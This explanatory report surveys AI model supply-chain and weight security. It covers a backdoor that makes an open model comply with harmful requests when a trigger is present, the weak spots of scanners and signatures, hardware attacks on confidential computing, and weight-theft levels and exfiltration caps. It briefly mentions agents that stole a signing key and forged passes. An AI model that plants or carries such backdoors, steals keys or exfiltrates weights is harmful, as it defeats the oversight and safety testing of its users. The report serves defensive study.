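Fogel and colleagues trained these parts on pairs of inputs that were identical except for a trigger. The model learned to do what the attacker wanted when the trigger was present and to behave as before otherwise. They first tried this on a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters that chose among five tools. It made the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. When they restored the original entries or shut the gates, the attack worked at most 0.32% of the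 time, which confirms that the backdoor depended on the memory.

They then changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized open model, to make it comply with harmful requests. They altered only the parts that convert and weigh the entries in its table, not the table itself.

| Set of harmful requests | Success with the trigger | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
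| AdvBench | 64.0% | 0.0% |

Anyone who runs an open model can already train away its refusals, so this backdoor gives them little. It is more useful against a company that downloads the altered model and offers it to the public. The model would refuse harmful requests in the company's tests, but a customer who knew the trigger could get answers to about half of them.

A company can easily stop the attack if it has a trustworthy original to compare the file with. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim loads the altered file without checking it, and they provide a program that detects such changes beforehand. The check has to cover the whole model because some designs allow a developer to distribute the memory separately, and a company that verified only the main network would miss the attack.

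Without an original, the company has to examine the model itself. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* explains that a patient analyst can work out everything a compiled program does, but nobody can yet do that with a large model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) offers a scanner for the purpose. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, detection methods missed many backdoors, which is a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a model has none.

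### What a signature proves

Companies can avoid some of this guesswork with digital signatures, which the dishonest supplier described by Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. The publisher signs a fingerprint of the model file with its secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can check the signature against their own copy, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

In joint guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that companies establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because testing cannot show whether it is the file the developer published. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an unresolved risk.

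Signatures favor the defender because signing and checking a file take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model. Without the key, someone who has swapped the file can't produce a valid signature with any realistic amount of computation. A signature that covered the memory would expose the BadEngram changes. A signature would also have exposed the software that OpenAI's agents stored under a trusted name if the machines had checked for one.

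An intruder's best way around model signing is to steal the signing key. The agents at Hugging Face did something similar with the system that identified its internal users. They stole the key that signed digital passes and used it to make valid passes of their own. A publisher should therefore keep its model-signing key away from the machines that distribute its models, so that an intruder who breaks into those machines doesn't also get the key.

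Even an uncompromised key only shows who signed the file. The person behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it with their own key, and the check would have passed for anyone who didn't know which key was OpenAI's. An honest developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model, and everyone who downloads it will get the backdoor intact.

A signature also covers only one exact version of a file, while people who share open models constantly compress, retrain and combine them. In its investigation, Hugging Face used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 published by Nvidia. A signature from Z.ai on the original file couldn't have verified that copy, so Hugging Face would have needed one from Nvidia and a reason to trust Nvidia's handling of the model.

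### Encrypting a model while it runs

A company can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while sending them between machines, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment can copy the weights from its memory. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to prevent this. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. Some recent Nvidia graphics chips extend this protection to the calculations they run.

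The owner of a model also needs to know that a remote machine has this protection. The hardware produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of what kind of chip it is and what software it has loaded. The owner checks this statement before sending the key that decrypts the weights. This lets a developer run a model in someone else's data centre without trusting the staff there. It would also protect the weights from an outside intruder who had taken over the host machine, as a customer could by exploiting the 2025 flaw in Nvidia's container software.

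Confidential computing wouldn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the protected area. If Hugging Face had run its dataset software in such an area, the agents' commands would have run there too and could have read whatever that software could read. Confidential computing reduces the number of programs and people the owner has to trust, but the owner still has to patch the remaining programs.

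Researchers have also broken the hardware protection. In 2025 a team from KU Leuven and British universities published Battering RAM, an attack on Intel's and AMD's versions that uses a device costing about $50. The attacker fits the device between the processor and the memory, where it redirects data without the processor detecting it. That October, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, which works on newer memory and needs equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered the secret keys used to sign attestations. They could then forge attestations and use them to make an unprotected machine appear to be running Nvidia's protected mode.

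The equipment fits within the budget RAND assigns to a hobbyist attacker, but both attacks require physical access to the server, which a hobbyist wouldn't have. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. The people best placed to carry out these attacks are the data centre's own staff, or a state that can recruit or compel them. Confidential computing is supposed to guard against these attackers, among others.

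Software updates are of limited help here because both attacks exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Manufacturers chose this method because it is fast enough for large amounts of memory. They can change it in future chips, which would make them somewhat slower, but a company that already owns thousands of current chips has to rely on locks, cameras and careful hiring.

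## Surveys and expert judgement on incidents and stolen weights

A company dividing up its security budget needs to know how often each attack happens, and nobody has good figures for that.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 is one of the largest surveys to cover AI security incidents. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data, and IBM, which sells security products, paid for the work. Of the 600 organisations surveyed, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered one. Of those that reported a breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

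All 600 organisations had recently suffered a data breach of some kind, so the 13% overstates the rate for companies in general. The figure also combines very different events, such as reading customers' conversations through a badly secured chatbot and stealing the model's weights.

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations about securing their machine-learning systems. Poisoning was the attack most often named as the main worry, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The sample was small and predates ChatGPT, and it measures worry rather than actual attacks. In 2024 Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners and found that researchers often assume attackers know more about a system than they could learn in practice. Attacks may therefore succeed less often against many ordinary companies than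 they do in the laboratory.

Incident databases contain real events, but only those that someone noticed and made public. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports and includes accidents as well as attacks. ATLAS, a catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE, lists criminals' attacks alongside researchers' demonstrations. Neither database records how many systems were at risk or how many attempts failed, so their counts can't be converted into frequencies.

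### Why poisoning may look rare

No developer of a leading language model appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider poisoned its training data. One much-discussed possible case involves Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But seven of the ten cited articles from the network, which suggests that they found the claims through a web search and could have repeated them even if their training data was clean.

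Perhaps few people have tried to poison training data. An attacker who poisons web text may wait a year to learn whether it worked, and the easiest behaviour to plant, producing gibberish after a trigger, is of little use to a criminal. Prompt injection gives faster results and costs less.

Developers may also have missed backdoors in their models. The scanners in the earlier experiments failed to detect many backdoors even when the defender knew roughly what to look for. A developer that found one could retrain the model, and would have little reason to embarrass itself by announcing the discovery.

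The absence of public reports of poisoned models is weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers poison two leading models in a year, and developers detect half of such cases and publish half of those they detect. Each case then has a 25% chance of becoming public, and there is a 56% chance (0.75²) that neither does. The public record would therefore probably show no poisoning, just as it would if nobody had tried.

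Mandatory reporting would make the record more informative. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a policy proposal from June, classifies the theft of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them, as a critical safety incident. That definition would cover an intruder who edits the weights directly, but it is less clear that it would cover someone who alters them by planting text on a website that the developer then uses for training.

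### Counting papers instead of attacks

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 academic reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, there were 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Another 21 surveys leaned more heavily towards attacks, with an average ratio of 2.15 to 1 among the 15 for which Zhang could calculate one.

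The ratio varies enormously with the subject of the review.

| Subject | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box adversarial attacks | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Copying a network by measuring physical signals from its hardware | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Model stealing in general | 76 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Copying models stored on users' devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Filters against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
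| Certified defences | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |

Much of this imbalance reflects how the reviewers chose their subjects, because a review cites work on its own subject, whether that is attacks or certified defences. Zhang argues that a few outliers don't explain the imbalance, since 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences. That is true of its direction, but its size depends heavily on single reviews. Adding up the 16 lists without removing duplicates gives a ratio of attacks to defences of 1.40. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified defences instead raises it to 1.92.

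Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show that attackers have the advantage. An attack paper needs to break only one system once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many systems, against attackers who adapt, without making the model much worse. Companies also keep many of their defences secret. The ratio also varied by venue in Zhang's sample. Security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues published 1.12. Some leading AI conferences, such as NeurIPS, published more defence papers than attack papers.

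The count also includes papers regardless of whether their methods worked. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested would all count as defence papers, although most of them failed. And one sound method of signing files protects against tampering however many papers describe new ways to tamper. Zhang's figures are good evidence that researchers have more to gain from publishing attacks, but judging which side has the advantage requires looking at the papers' results and the resources needed to use their methods.

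### What is known about stolen weights

The public record on weight theft is even thinner. When RAND (2024) published its study of how to protect model weights, it knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model of its day had permanently leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak involved a break-in. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

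The argument therefore has to rely mostly on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people according to the report's methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Eighteen were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and most of the rest were security specialists from government or industry. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study.

The team compiled 38 ways to steal weights. It included a method if it found a real attack that had used the method successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts said they knew of secret cases. The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and discussed the scores in workshops.

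The scores assume an average technology company with basic security, not a leading AI laboratory, and success means any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker will probably get the weights. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team describes each final score as a rough centre of opinion, not an exact average.

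The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They disagreed about states, spies and physical break-ins, which are the threats that matter most for the best-protected models. But they agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and the Meta and Mistral leaks fit that view, since both models leaked through people their developers had trusted.

RAND argues that the danger is greater than known attacks suggest. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, and state intruders often go unnoticed for years. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. People who work on secret attacks see many of them and may overestimate how common they are elsewhere.

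States may also pay less per attack than the usual estimates suggest. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser exploit that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it in several operations, so each further theft costs much less. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the attacker's smallest sufficient budget falls, and the same defence gives worse value for money.

### RAND's five security levels

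RAND drew up five security levels from these scores and further consultation. Each level corresponds to one step on RAND's scale of attackers and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, and a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security tests |
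| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | No direct copying of weights by staff, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those powers | A completely isolated network and eight layers |

Security layers are independent if each should hold even when all the others fail. A state with a 50% chance of getting through each of eight independent layers would get through all eight about once in 256 attempts. Real layers are seldom this independent, because the same administrator may manage several of them.

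RAND meant the levels as a guide for security teams, so a company can't earn an official SL3 certificate. A system qualifies for SL1 to SL4 if it can "likely" stop the attackers specified for that level, but SL5, the top level, requires only a plausible claim that it would. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted the framework to research know-how, with 44 methods of attack and five levels of their own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the original framework's top level, SL5, on behalf of a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading laboratories. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The March draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

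The draft also covers training data, which RAND's study left out. It requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until both software and people have checked it for poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current detection isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. So a laboratory could build the isolated site they describe and still let in a backdoor through the training data.

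### Reducing access

Letting fewer people and programs access the weights is the cheapest way to make them harder to steal. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and at most 50 should be able to work with them freely, in a room whose computers have no outside connection. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out. Some experts wanted at most a few dozen people in total to have access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

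Everyone else would use programs that run the model without revealing its weights. These programs need careful checking, because even a function that returns one weight per call could let an insider rebuild the file by calling it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to give up these tools or rewrite them.

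RAND also recommends screening staff, making suspicious behaviour easy to report and requiring at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. It cites an American defence study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting would have helped there, but in most cases nobody had noticed anything.

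### Limiting outgoing data

The large size of model weights favours the defender. If a model's weights fill a file of 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes, and the hardware lets no more than 1 megabyte a second leave the building, sending the file takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A thief who could have copied it in minutes over a fast connection would have to avoid detection for that long.

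A thief can shorten that time. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well. Some models consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of the file might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. If the cap applies to each connection separately, the thief can also use several at once.

| What the thief does | Data to send | Total speed | Time |
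|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the whole file | 1,000 GB | 1 MB a second | 11.6 days |
| Compresses it to a quarter of its size | 250 GB | 1 MB a second | 2.9 days |
| Also uses ten connections, each with its own cap | 250 GB | 10 MB a second | 6.9 hours |
| Also takes only a quarter of the model | 62.5 GB | 10 MB a second | 1.7 hours |
| Carries a drive out of the building | Any amount | No cap applies | As long as the copying takes |

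The time a theft takes helps defenders only if someone notices the theft before it ends. Hugging Face cut off its intruders about two days after they first got into its machines. A response that fast would have stopped the theft in the second row with less than a day to spare, but the thefts in the next two rows would already have finished.

RAND therefore proposes much tighter limits for research systems. One of its examples caps total output at 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the 1-terabyte model, that is about 317 bytes a second, and the compressed copy would take 25 years to send. Another example gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need about 21 years to send the copy, but an intruder who controlled 50 accounts would need five months. The second example is much looser than the first for a model of this size, and the total across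 all accounts matters more than any one person's allowance.

The experts disagreed sharply about these caps. Some thought them an excellent defence that honest users would hardly notice, while others thought them useless against theft and ruinous for legitimate work. The two sides may have had different settings in mind. A researcher who needs only test scores can work within a tight cap, but a public chatbot can't. A hypothetical service that sends 150 million answers a day, at 2,000 bytes each, would send 300 gigabytes a day, more than the whole compressed model. A thief could try to hide pieces of the weights among those answers, so the host would have to inspect the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

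Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction. Their cap depends on the weights being much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave, and they call for other controls where this isn't the case. To stay under the cap, a laboratory could discard the model's reasoning before releasing an answer, or combine many results into a summary.

A software cap can fail if an intruder takes over the machine that enforces it, so both proposals put the cap in hardware at the higher levels. No cap can stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive. To prevent that, a laboratory has to search people at the door, disable the ports on its machines and keep staff from being alone with the hardware.

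### Isolating the hardware

In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the research network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights are kept in smaller *weight enclaves*, each inside a single building. An enclave runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send it work and receive results up to a size cap. Anything larger has to travel on an encrypted drive under guard.

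The design also calls for confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw as an important next step. Current chips do not meet SL5's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend partly on the main processor to keep their memory private, and manufacturers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. New chips take years to design, so a laboratory that wants better ones in 2029 has to press manufacturers now.

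### What the developers claim

Leading developers publicly describe some of these protections but say little about how well the protections work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, and hopes its current measures will remain enough. It also says it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. It left some details out of the public version to avoid helping attackers.

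OpenAI tightened its controls in August, when it realised its Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger encryption of the weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access among the changes. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk and needed stronger safeguards even during development.

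These are the companies' own accounts. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate Astra's capabilities before release, but this would not test whether the model could be stolen. Anthropic's (2023) safety policy, since revised several times, now lets the trust overseeing the company request an outside review of its risk reports. A reviewer can find weak reasoning by reading a report, but someone has to test the servers to find one that is unsecured.

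Outsiders therefore don't know which of RAND's levels any company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, said this isn't publicly stated anywhere and could give only a personal estimate. RAND separately studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to follow security rules, and concluded that a working system needs both verification and enforcement. AI developers can currently set their own goals and grade themselves. A company's claim of strong security is weak evidence if it has never published a failed test, though the claim may still be true.

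### Can a company keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND itself concluded that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state, and that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

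Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful about securing equipment than about vetting staff. They think a private company may be unable to vet its staff well enough, because it lacks a government's legal powers and secret records. They also leave open whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand an attack by a state, even if the data passes through two encryption devices from different makers. If no link can, laboratories may be unable to train one model across several distant data centres, because carrying data between them on physical drives would be far too slow for current training methods.

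RAND's experts disagreed most about the security measures that would slow research or make it harder to work together. A researcher at an isolated site can't download a new code package in the middle of an experiment, use familiar tools that read the weights, or bring in a phone. New code must be tested and approved before it can run near the model. A company that adopts such measures alone also risks falling behind its rivals. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy now recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

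Anthropic's own plans show how unsettled the question is. In May, according to *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of its roadmap, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also begun to put some of the controls into its working systems and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security, which matters most against an insider carrying a drive or a state that has recruited someone in the data centre. Anthropic hasn't published how much the isolation slowed its researchers, so other companies still have to guess how much it would slow theirs.
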